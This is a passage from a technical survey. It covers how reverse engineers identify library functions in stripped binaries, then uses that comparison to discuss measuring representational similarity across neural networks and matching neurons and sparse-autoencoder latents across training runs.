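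Sometimes this method cannot tell two functions apart, such as setcontext and swapcontext, which make the same system call with the same fixed argument. In 8% of its identifications, unstrip returned several names, about two on average. The table counts only cases where it returned a single name. If a list containing the right name also counts, its recall rises to at least 99%. Its precision was between 98% and 100%.

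unstrip does well partly because wrappers are an easy target for it. Most library functions make no system calls themselves, so this description wouldn't work for them. The test programs also contained nothing except library functions. The tests therefore couldn't show how often either tool would give a library name to a function written by a program's author, which is the most harmful error in the hypothetical case.

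### Functions that disappear into their callers

A signature can only match a library function that still exists as a separate function in the binary. Optimising compilers often inline a function, copying its body into the function that calls it and then simplifying the combined code. *Learning to Find Usages of Library Functions in Optimized Binaries* (Ahmed, Devanbu and Sawant, 2021) gives an example in which a program uses strcpy to copy the text "/mgmt/". The optimised binary has no call to strcpy and instead writes the number 0x6d676d2f into memory, which is how the processor stores the characters "/mgm", and then writes the rest. Ghidra recovered the three other calls in that function but not strcpy.

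Ahmed and colleagues found that compilers inlined, at some optimisation level, 365 of 724 popular library functions in the projects they examined. Losing such calls can hide a program's purpose. The researchers cite earlier work in which six calls to a kernel interface, appearing together, were enough for reverse engineers to identify malware.

To measure the problem, they compiled open-source C projects from GitHub and ran the binaries through two decompilers, Ghidra and Hex-Rays. They compared the library calls each decompiler found in a function with those in the source code. They also trained FUNCRE, a neural network that reads Ghidra's output and predicts which inlined functions it contains. The table gives precision first and recall second, with optimisation increasing from top to bottom.

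| Optimisation level | Hex-Rays | Ghidra | Ghidra with FUNCRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | 81%, 53% | 87%, 53% | 80%, 59% |
| O2 | 62%, 44% | 68%, 39% | 67%, 45% |
| O3 | 43%, 43% | 52%, 39% | 53%, 43% |
| Of | 69%, 28% | 58%, 21% | 62%, 34% |

The low precision is surprising given IDA's perfect score in the glibc tests. The scoring partly explains it, because a name had to match the source exactly. A decompiler that found printf_chk, a variant of printf, lost a point. Some apparent errors were real calls from macros or functions in other files. The researchers checked ten functions with apparent false matches from Hex-Rays and found genuine errors in seven. The two studies also measured different things. Jacobson and colleagues tested the names of whole library functions, while Ahmed and colleagues tested lists of calls inside other code, which depend on the entire decompiler and not just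 on FLIRT.

FUNCRE raised recall at every level. On the calls that Ghidra missed, it had a precision of 64% and a recall of 46%. Precision fell to 54% when the test files came from projects not in the training data. FUNCRE usually did poorly on functions that appeared fewer than about 50 times in training. It can show that a function probably contains an inlined strcpy, but not which lines contain it.

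### Finding the library and its version

An analyst checking a device for a vulnerable version of a library needs to identify the library and its version, but doesn't need to name every function. *Automatic Library Version Identification, an Exploration of Techniques* (Rinsma, 2017) compared six ways of doing this. Some used the structure of the code, and two used readable text in the file, such as error messages and copyright notices.

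Rinsma took a small program that reads and writes JPEG images and statically linked it with nine versions of the library libjpeg. After stripping the nine programs, he compared each with 188 library versions. The best method, also one of the simplest, divided the number of strings that two files share by the number that occur in either. It ranked the correct version first for all nine programs. A variant that allowed for small differences between strings did so for eight. The methods based on code did worse, and one of them ranked a completely different library first for several programs.

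A second test used castget, a podcast downloader that contains three libraries. Two of them were in the database, and exact string comparison ranked them highest, with scores of 19% and 11%, while the next library scored 2.5%. The method found the right version of curl but the wrong version of id3lib, because the database had only one version of id3lib. The scores are low because the method compares a library with the whole program, most of which is other code. They would be even lower if a program used only part of a library, and *BinCoFer* notes that developers often copy only the key functions.

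Strings probably work well because compilers rearrange instructions but usually leave text unchanged. However, anyone who wants to hide a library can encrypt or alter its strings, and some libraries contain hardly any distinctive text. Rinsma assumed that nobody had obfuscated the files, which is reasonable for most device software but much less so for malware.

### Why signatures fail to match

The bytes of a library function depend on the library's version and on the compiler, its version and its settings. *Beyond Embeddings* (Gagnon, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the settings alone can change the bytes, using MD5Init, a function that prepares an MD5 checksum calculation. Without optimisation, the paper's x86-64 listing of MD5Init has 15 instructions, one of which calls another function. At optimisation level O3 it has five instructions and no call, so a signature for either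 form would be useless for finding the other.

Because these differences multiply, a library with ten releases, compiled with five versions of a compiler at four optimisation levels, could exist in 200 builds for each type of processor. Some of these builds will contain identical copies of a function, but nobody can assume this in advance. The source code of glibc's sethostid is the same in releases 2.3.2 and 2.5, but Jacobson and colleagues found that the compiled function makes its system calls directly in the older release and calls other wrapper functions in the newer one.

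Signatures may fail to match even when they are made with the right library version and settings. *Plugin focus*, a guest article by Unterbrink for Hex-Rays, describes an attempt to make signatures for Nim, a programming language that some malware authors use. He compiled Nim's runtime library, made a signature file from it, and applied the file to a small test program compiled with the same settings. IDA recognised far too few functions and missed even the one that prints text, although the signature file contained it. The runtime library's source code has special instructions for building it as a separate library, and these had changed the function, so the library's copy set up its working memory differently and made additional calls.

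Unterbrink solved this by writing a script that generates Nim programs containing a call to each library function. Compiling these programs produces the functions in the form they have in ordinary Nim programs, and one can then make signatures from them. The script took more than a week to write because Nim's syntax is so varied.

Malware authors can also cause mismatches deliberately, for instance by choosing unusual compiler settings or changing a library's source code. A single extra instruction at the start of a function is enough to prevent a FLIRT match.

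Tool makers respond by producing signatures in bulk. With IDA 9.0, Hex-Rays released thousands of new ones, covering Go 1.10 to 1.23, Rust 1.77 to 1.81, Microsoft's C++ libraries, and dozens of Ubuntu and Debian packages for many types of processor. Hex-Rays also promised to update them automatically whenever the original software changes. According to Hex-Rays' *Introducing IDA 9.1*, IDA can now detect which version of Rust produced a binary and generate signatures for that version. This should help most with the standard library, because the Rust version doesn't reveal the versions of the program's other libraries.

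*stelftools* (Akabane, Okamoto and Kawayoya, 2023) applies a similar approach to malware for internet-connected devices, which run on many kinds of processor. It uses a separate configuration for each toolchain, the set of compiler and libraries that produced a program. For example, one configuration covers a particular release of a 64-bit RISC-V toolchain that uses the C library musl. Bulk signatures keep the precision of exact matching, but someone must first have built the right version of the library, so the signatures cannot cover a library that a developer has modified privately.

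### Matching similar code

The alternative is to search for functions similar to a known one. Thomas Dullien of Google's Project Zero security research team built FunctionSimSearch to do this. He writes in *Helping researchers find 0ld days* that he wanted to find old, vulnerable copies of open-source libraries inside other programs, where different compilers and private changes make exact matching unreliable.

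FunctionSimSearch reduces each function to a 128-bit hash. It starts from the function's features, which are constants, short sequences of instructions, and small pieces of its control-flow graph, which shows the order in which parts of the code can run. Each feature has its own pattern of 128 bits. For each position, the tool adds 1 for every feature that has a 1 there and subtracts 1 for every feature that has a 0. The hash has a 1 at each position where the total is positive and a 0 everywhere else.

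With four bits instead of 128, a function might have the features 1011, 1001 and 0011. The totals are +1, −3, +1 and +3, so the hash is 1011. If a different compiler turns the third feature into 0110, the totals become +1, −1, +1 and +1, and the hash is still 1011. Larger changes alter some bits, but functions that share most of their features usually have similar hashes. With a checksum like FLIRT's CRC16, similar inputs usually produce dissimilar values.

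The user has to decide how many bits may differ. In Dullien's test, with a limit of about 25 bits, the tool found roughly half of the correct matches, and about 20% of its results were irrelevant. With a limit of 35 bits, it found 55%, but half of its results were irrelevant. If the 25-bit limit worked equally well on the hypothetical program, the tool would produce about 500 right names and 125 wrong ones. An analyst could use these names as suggestions, but would have to check each one before skipping the function.

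Similarity search finds copies that exact signatures would probably miss. Dullien searched the system files of Windows 10 for code from libtiff, an image library, and found that WindowsCodecs.dll contained a version of libtiff 3.9.5 that Microsoft had changed significantly. The tool matched a function called PackBitsEncode with about 85% of the bits in agreement, and Microsoft's debugging symbols confirmed the name. *Unstripping Stripped Binaries* describes a match between code that differed even more. BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of two programs, was used to transfer names from an old copy of WordPerfect to a stripped one. The old copy was for SPARC processors and the stripped one for Intel's i386, so the machine instructions were entirely different.

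Unrelated functions can score as high as real matches. When Dullien searched a Microsoft file for code from the program UnRAR, one function's signature agreed with a known function's in 125 of 128 bits. Both functions check several values in a data structure and return true or false, but their source code is unrelated. A genuine copy of memcpy_s, a function that copies memory, also scored 125. A much larger function that Dullien considered a real match scored only 106, so no cut-off could have accepted both real matches and excluded the false one.

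FunctionSimSearch also estimates how often a match would occur by chance, which for one score of 108 was once in 12 billion searches. This estimate is reasonable for random bits, but code isn't random, because programmers solve similar problems in similar ways and small functions have only so many possible forms. The same difficulty arises when comparing features in separately trained neural networks.

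Binary Ninja, a competitor of IDA, separates exact matches from approximate ones. Version 6.0, released in 2026, can use WARP to find exact matches between functions and BinDiff to find functions with a similar structure. It reports a similarity and a confidence for each match, and lets the analyst compare the two functions side by side before transferring names and comments. Analysts can also add other tools to check the matches. Ghidra offers both kinds of matching too, with Function ID for known library functions and BSim for similar ones.

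### Learning what makes functions similar

Dullien's basic method gives every feature equal weight, although some are much more useful than others for telling functions apart. The opening instructions, for example, are nearly always the same. He therefore trained the tool on pairs of functions, some from the same source code and some not. With a limit of 10 bits, training reduced the share of irrelevant results from about 15% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of correct matches found from about 45% to 33%.

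Most of what the tool learned applied only to functions whose other builds were in its training data. For these, training increased the average difference between unrelated and related pairs from just over 10 bits to almost 25. For functions that were not in the training data in any form, it rose only from 11.4 to 12.8 bits. Dullien's model was very simple, and a more powerful one might learn more about how compilers change code in general.

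Newer systems use neural networks to turn each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for functions that do the same thing. *XFL* (2021) uses embeddings to predict labels for functions in stripped binaries. It can suggest a name for a function that isn't in any library, but the name is a guess about what the code does and doesn't identify the function as a copy of a known one.

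Gagnon and colleagues compared five embedding systems on 383,658 functions from seven open-source programs, including OpenSSL and SQLite. In one test, each system received a function compiled for one type of processor and had to find the same function, compiled for another type, among 1,000 candidates. The best system, CLAP, ranked the right one first 40% of the time. The next best did so 14% of the time, and the worst 0.1%, no better than guessing. Gagnon and colleagues suspect that the systems overfit their training data.

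Their own method asks a language model to describe each function in a fixed format, including its inputs, its notable constants, whether it contains a loop, and what it seems to be for. It then searches for functions with overlapping descriptions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method ranked the right function first 42% of the time, without special training. With Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small model that runs on a single graphics card, it did so only 13% of the time. Since larger models did better, current ones would probably improve on these results.

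An analyst can read the descriptions and see why two functions matched, which is impossible with a list of numbers. But the descriptions can be wrong. For two builds of a function that prepares a SHA-384 checksum, the model correctly labelled the purpose of one as initialization but labelled the other undetermined. The method is also slower than FLIRT. The small model took about 10 seconds per function, or five and a half hours for a program with 2,000 functions.

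In these tests, the right answer was always among the candidates. In a real program, many functions were written by the program's author and aren't in any database, but a search that ranks candidates will still rank one first for each of them. The tool has to reject weak matches to avoid naming the author's code after library functions. A test that measures only how often the right candidate comes first doesn't measure how well the tool rejects weak matches.

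## Similarity of whole representations across networks

Two networks can compute the same thing with entirely different numbers, so many studies compare relations between inputs instead of individual coordinates. Researchers give both networks the same pictures or sentences and check whether inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. They don't have to match individual neurons between the networks, and the networks can be of different sizes.

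### Two measures of agreement

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the simpler of the two common measures. For each of *n* inputs, one lists the *k* other inputs with the closest activations in network A, and does the same for network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

overlap = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*,

where *N*ᴬ(*i*) is the set of neighbours of input *i* in network A.

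Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes all pairs of inputs into account. One first subtracts each neuron's average from its activations. Then, for every pair of inputs *i* and *j*, one multiplies their activations coordinate by coordinate and adds the products. The result is a similarity *K*ᵢⱼ in network A and *L*ᵢⱼ in network B, and

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

with each sum running over all pairs. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 if the two tables of similarities are the same up to a constant factor.

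The two measures can disagree. Suppose each network has a single neuron, with these activations for six pictures:

| | cat | dog | car | truck | oak | pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −6 | −4 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | −6 | −4 | 4 | 6 |

In both networks, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the car's is the truck and the oak's is the pine, so the overlap at *k* = 1 is perfect. But network A has the vehicles in the middle and network B has the animals there. With one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows, (56/106)², or 0.28.

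### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Photographs and sentences come from the same world, and on this view large networks converge towards the same statistical model of it. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

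The first test compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs, using neighbour overlap with *k* = 10. Models that did well on more of 19 other vision tasks were more similar to one another. The second test compared vision models given 1,024 images from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. Huh and colleagues calculated the overlap for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models.

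The highest score was 0.16, so the models shared an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum score of 1 was mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why representations converge across networks. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. The paper also proves that certain idealised learners end up with the same similarities between events whether they observe them as images or as text. The proof requires every observation to determine the event completely, but a caption leaves out some of what a photograph shows. In line with this, image and text representations agreed more in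 the paper's experiments when the captions were more detailed.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because it may not matter exactly how similarly a network represents two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. This is reasonable, but it means their main evidence concerned close neighbours, while their hypothesis was about the whole representation.

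### What unrelated networks would score

As in Dullien's search for copied code, a high similarity score is weak evidence that two networks are alike if unrelated networks often score just as high. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways in which larger models can score higher without being more alike.

One factor is width, the number of neurons in a layer. For example, networks A and B might each have a layer of 1,000 neurons, whose activations on 1,001 inputs are all independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA can equivalently be calculated from covariances between neurons, by adding up the squared covariances between A's neurons and B's neurons and dividing by the square root of the product of the corresponding totals within A and within B.

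The covariance between a neuron in A and one in B is zero on average, but in a finite sample it is hardly ever exactly zero. Its square averages 1/(*n* − 1), here 1/1,000. There are a million pairs of neurons, so the squares add up to about 1,000. Within network A, pairs of different neurons also contribute about 1,000. Each neuron's covariance with itself is about 1, which adds another 1,000. The total is therefore about 2,000 for A, and the same for B, so

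CKA ≈ 1,000 / √(2,000 × 2,000) = 0.5,

even though the networks have nothing in common.

By the same arithmetic, two random layers of equal width *d* score about *d*/(*n* − 1 + *d*). This chance level, or null baseline, is roughly *d*/*n* when there are many more inputs than neurons, and it approaches 1 as the layers get wider. Some comparisons in the Platonic setting had eight times as many dimensions as inputs, which gives a baseline of 0.89 by this formula. Activations in trained networks are correlated, so their baseline is usually lower, but it still depends on the model. Width also inflates the score of networks that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues proved that CKA can approach 1 as width grows, even when the number of inputs and the true similarity stay fixed.

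The chance baseline for neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the width. With 1,001 inputs and *k* = 10, each of an input's ten neighbours in A has a 10 in 1,000 chance of also being among its ten neighbours in B, so the expected overlap is 0.01.

The other source of inflation is depth, because deeper models have more pairs of layers that could score high by chance. Comparing every layer of a 30-layer model with every layer of a 40-layer model produces 1,200 scores, and the highest of 1,200 chance results will be well above the average. In simulations with random layers, the best CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

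### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffle the inputs of one model, so that the activations for a picture of a cat might be paired with those for a caption about a bridge. Each model's activations stay exactly as they were, but any real correspondence between the models is gone. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this several hundred times. A threshold τ marks the level that only 5% of the scores exceed, and the calibrated score is

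max(0, (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)).

An observed CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, for example, and any score below the threshold becomes zero.

They applied this to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, using the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
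|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. Calibration weakened the evidence that CKA increases with capability, but a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend. The trend in neighbour overlap hardly changed.

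Inputs had similar neighbours across the models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues tested this with a version of CKA that counts only inputs that are very close together and is sensitive to their exact distances. Its raw scores were near 1 but fell close to zero after calibration. The researchers therefore proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge only on shared local neighbourhoods.

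### Larger collections of inputs

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs is a fairly broad neighbourhood. If the collection contains only a few cars, they will be one another's neighbours in both a vision model and a language model, because nothing else is closer. With a million inputs, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car photographed from the same angle, while its nearest neighbour in the language model is a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agreement between models would persist in larger collections.

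For one vision model and one language model, the overlap in nearest neighbours at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when *k* grew in proportion to the collection, always covering the nearest 1% of inputs. Image and text models therefore share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. On this reading, the neighbourhoods that remained after calibration were also fairly coarse, since ten is about 1% of 1,024.

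Two vision models or two language models stayed strongly aligned in the same large collections, so the decline wasn't an unavoidable effect of using more inputs. Short captions didn't fully explain it either. When Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write captions of up to 500 words, agreement between images and text stopped improving at 100 to 250 words and remained well below the agreement between two vision models.

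In newer language models, alignment with vision levelled off instead of continuing the 2024 trend when performance was measured by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to text prediction.

### Structure and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the Aristotelian conclusion for a different reason. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If the trend in one measure holds up and the trend in the other doesn't, either difference could be responsible.

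You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances to separate them. They used the minimum spanning tree, the *n* − 1 links that connect all the inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. After calibration, it rose with model capability much as neighbour overlap did. They concluded that networks also converge on a global structure.

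They then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks:

weight = exp(−|log *D*ᴬ − log *D*ᴮ| / τ),

where *D* is the length after rescaling and τ, unrelated to the threshold above, sets how much difference to tolerate. At τ = 0.1, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. At τ = 0.01, both kept about 6%.

The last figure is less damaging than it sounds, because at τ = 0.01 a 1% difference in length already reduces the weight to 37%, so almost any pair of networks would do badly. The 39% at τ = 0.1 is roughly what one would expect if shared neighbours typically differed in distance by a tenth. The trend with capability also flattened as the requirement became stricter, which is more informative. More capable models were more alike in which inputs they placed close together, but not clearly more alike in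 the exact distances.

### The case for global convergence

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) give the strongest defence of the Platonic side, arguing that part of what the critics found is due to their methods. They mainly object to combining calibration with a search for the best layers. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary substantially. In the random example above, the effective dimension is 500, which gives the baseline of 500/1,000, or 0.5. The layer with the highest chance level need not be the one with the best real match.

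Suppose the best match has a CKA of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.1, while another layer of the same model has a chance level of 0.4. In a shuffled comparison, the highest score will usually come from that other layer, so the threshold will be about 0.4. The best match then gets a calibrated score of 0.17, rather than the 0.44 it would get if calibrated against its own chance level. If larger models contain more layers with high chance levels, calibration can erase a real trend.

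Shi and colleagues found this pattern in several families of language models. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ and from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1. For Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the chance level, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best pair, the calibrated trend kept its direction in every family.

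This reopens the question of global convergence but does not settle it. Two of the four families had only three model sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. The results also depended on how the researchers rescaled the activations. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size under the method used in 2024, but fell under a simpler one. The trend that survived calibration is therefore also less certain than it seemed.

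Their reply on spanning trees is more decisive. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the models they tested, these links made up about 88% of the links two trees shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap at *k* = 1. There were more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance, but they showed no established trend with model size.

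Shi and colleagues agree that a fixed *k* measures finer distinctions as the collection grows, and they attribute at least part of the falling overlap to this change of scale. Scores from collections of different sizes therefore aren't comparable, but image and text models still disagree at the finer scale.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why neighbours agree across networks more than distances do. They suppose that every object has a small set of attributes and that networks represent the object as a sum of directions, one per attribute. The attributes are the same for all networks, but their directions and strengths differ. Two objects that share many attributes will therefore be close together in any good network, but their exact distance will depend on the network.

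Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and compared the resulting lists of latent strengths. For image and text models, these lists were often more similar than the original activations. The similarity between language models and text-embedding models was also higher for common words than for rare ones, which suggests that networks learn similar representations only where they have enough data.

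Bangachev and colleagues doubt that random numbers are a good model for the effect of width, since real activations are highly structured. They suggest that wider layers are more alike partly because their attribute directions interfere less. This may be true, but the permutation test doesn't rely on the random-number model, because shuffling the inputs keeps whatever structure each network has.

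### What this means for signature matching

The debate has mostly been about images and text, a harder case than signature matching requires. Someone who builds a catalogue from one language model will want to use it on another, and the evidence for similarity between language models is better. Shi and colleagues compared copies of a small language model, Pythia-410M, trained from different seeds. Neighbour overlap at *k* = 10 stayed almost constant as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 inputs, while overlap between image and text models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of images from the same category and compared how the models ranked the distances between the captions. The rank correlations between models, including models from different families, were 0.94 to 0.98.

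Two layers can have a perfect similarity score even if their individual neurons don't match. Suppose one neuron in a layer responds to curves and another to fur. After a 45-degree rotation of the activation space, both neurons respond to mixtures of curves and fur. All distances between inputs stay the same, so CKA and neighbour overlap are both 1, but neither neuron has a counterpart in the original layer. The rotated layer still has directions for curves and fur, but the score isn't enough to locate them. Finding them requires matching individual neurons or latents, or learning a map from one space to the other.

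A high score can also depend on only a small part of what the networks represent. Koepke and colleagues found that three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA between image and text models. Two networks could score high by sharing a few broad distinctions, such as animals versus vehicles, while differing in thousands of narrower features that a catalogue would have to list.

Agreement between networks about which inputs are alike also doesn't determine what to call the similarity. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a representation responds to horses and also to cows seen at night, correlations alone can't show whether it stands for horses, with occasional mistakes, or for "horse or cow at night". Two networks could share this ambiguous response and get a perfect similarity score.

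Before matching, a researcher could still use calibrated whole-representation scores to choose which existing catalogue to try on a new network and which of its layers to search first, much as IDA uses a program's startup code to choose a signature file. A low score would be a reason not to expect many matches, but a high score wouldn't justify copying any labels.

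## Matching single neurons and dictionary features across training runs

FLIRT pairs one function in a program with one entry in a signature file. The closest equivalent for neural networks is to pair one neuron, or one SAE latent, with its counterpart from another training run. Such pairings can address two questions that people often confuse: whether two separately trained networks contain the same units, and whether two SAEs trained on the same network from different seeds find the same latents.

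When researchers use SAEs to compare two networks, any disagreement between SAEs trained on the same network is measurement error. Suppose two SAEs trained on one network share only 40% of their latents. SAEs trained on that network and an exact copy of it would then also share only 40%, even though the networks are identical. A result of 30% for two different networks would therefore be much closer to full agreement than it looks. Comparing neurons avoids this error because neurons are part of the network and can be compared without an SAE.

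### Neurons that recur across seeds

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li and colleagues paired single neurons of two networks by how closely their activations correlated on the same inputs. Some neurons had a clear partner in the other network. Others had none, although groups of them covered the same subspace as groups in the other network. (A subspace contains every activation that can be built from a given set of directions.) *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, later described curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, and in 2023 Dravid and colleagues reported "Rosetta Neurons", single units that recur across vision models.

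Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in language models. They used five copies of GPT2-medium that differed only in their seeds, and ran all five on 100 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlation will be high by chance. They therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which replaces the neurons with random mixtures of neurons. The difference is the neuron's excess correlation:

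excess(*i*) = average over the other copies of (highest correlation of *i* with a neuron − highest correlation of *i* with a mixture).

If a neuron's partners correlate with it at 0.8 and the best mixtures at 0.2, its excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called neurons with an excess above 0.5 universal. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and reached 4.16% in GPT2-small. The copies of each model differed only in their seeds, so models that also differ in design or training data would probably share fewer neurons.

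The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many respond to one particular word, and 18 of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to words beginning with it. Others respond to a comma in the previous position, to plurals, or to places in Canada. A catalogue limited to such neurons would be fairly reliable but would omit about 95% to 99% of each network's neurons.

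The networks may still have many features in common despite this low share. If a network spreads its features over many neurons, as superposition implies, two networks could represent exactly the same features without any pair of neurons matching. Gurnee and colleagues see the result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined when these neurons form. They applied the same rule to five copies of GPT2-small at three points in training. After 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through, 4.74% of neurons were universal, and after 300,000 steps 5.71% were. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next. The percentages depend on the cut-off. At 300,000 steps, requiring an excess of 0.4 would admit 11.33% of neurons, and requiring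 0.6 would admit 2.41%.

Nandan and colleagues also ablated neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer, while ablating the non-universal ones hardly changed them. If the second result covers all the non-universal neurons, GPT-2 barely uses about 94% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. The researchers may have ablated only some of them, since the paper calls them controls. A larger effect per universal neuron is still plausible, because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have larger weights than others in the same layer.

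### Pairing latents one to one

SAEs are supposed to solve the problem of polysemantic neurons, but their latents are harder to compare. The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the fifth latent of one SAE need not correspond to the fifth of another. Each latent also has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the rebuilt activation.

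Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair latents with the Hungarian algorithm. This is a standard method for matching two lists one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Take two SAEs with three latents each and these cosines between their decoder directions:

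| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A2 is closest to B1, but B1 is even closer to A1. Of the six ways to pair the latents, the best is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total cosine of 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.15 = 1.85. Pairing A2 with B1 and A1 with B2 instead would reduce the total to 1.55. A3 is paired with B3 because every latent must have a partner, even if the two are unrelated. Researchers therefore set a minimum cosine, usually 0.7, which only the first two pairs reach.

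Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They call a latent shared only if it has the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7. If the cosine between the encoder directions of A2 and B2 were 0.5, A1 would be the only shared latent.

Not all papers use this rule, so their percentages are often not comparable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores, which in the example would be 0.63 for the average of each latent's best cosine, two thirds for the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and one third for the share that also passes the encoder test.

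### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the matching algorithm paired it with a latent for characters inside longer words, at a similarity of 0.10. A latent may therefore represent something real even if a second SAE failed to isolate it.

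In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent is to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and took one as a reference. For each of its latents, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

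The unstable latents mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the rebuilt activations and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. Removing stable latents hurt prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, but in only 11% of those for stable latents. This is encouraging for a catalogue, because the entries that are hardest to match are mostly the ones an analyst would need least.

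The researchers also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any latents were stable, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well. The researchers could therefore detect this failure by checking reproducibility, but not from the descriptions alone.

How many latents reappear also depends on the SAE's settings, even when the network stays the same. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* strongest latents for each token and sets the others to zero. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three such SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three values of *k*, and called a latent stable if both of the other SAEs with the same *k* had a match for it. The share of stable latents was 64% at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256. At *k* = 256 most latents were hardly ever active, but even among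 the others only about 16% were stable.

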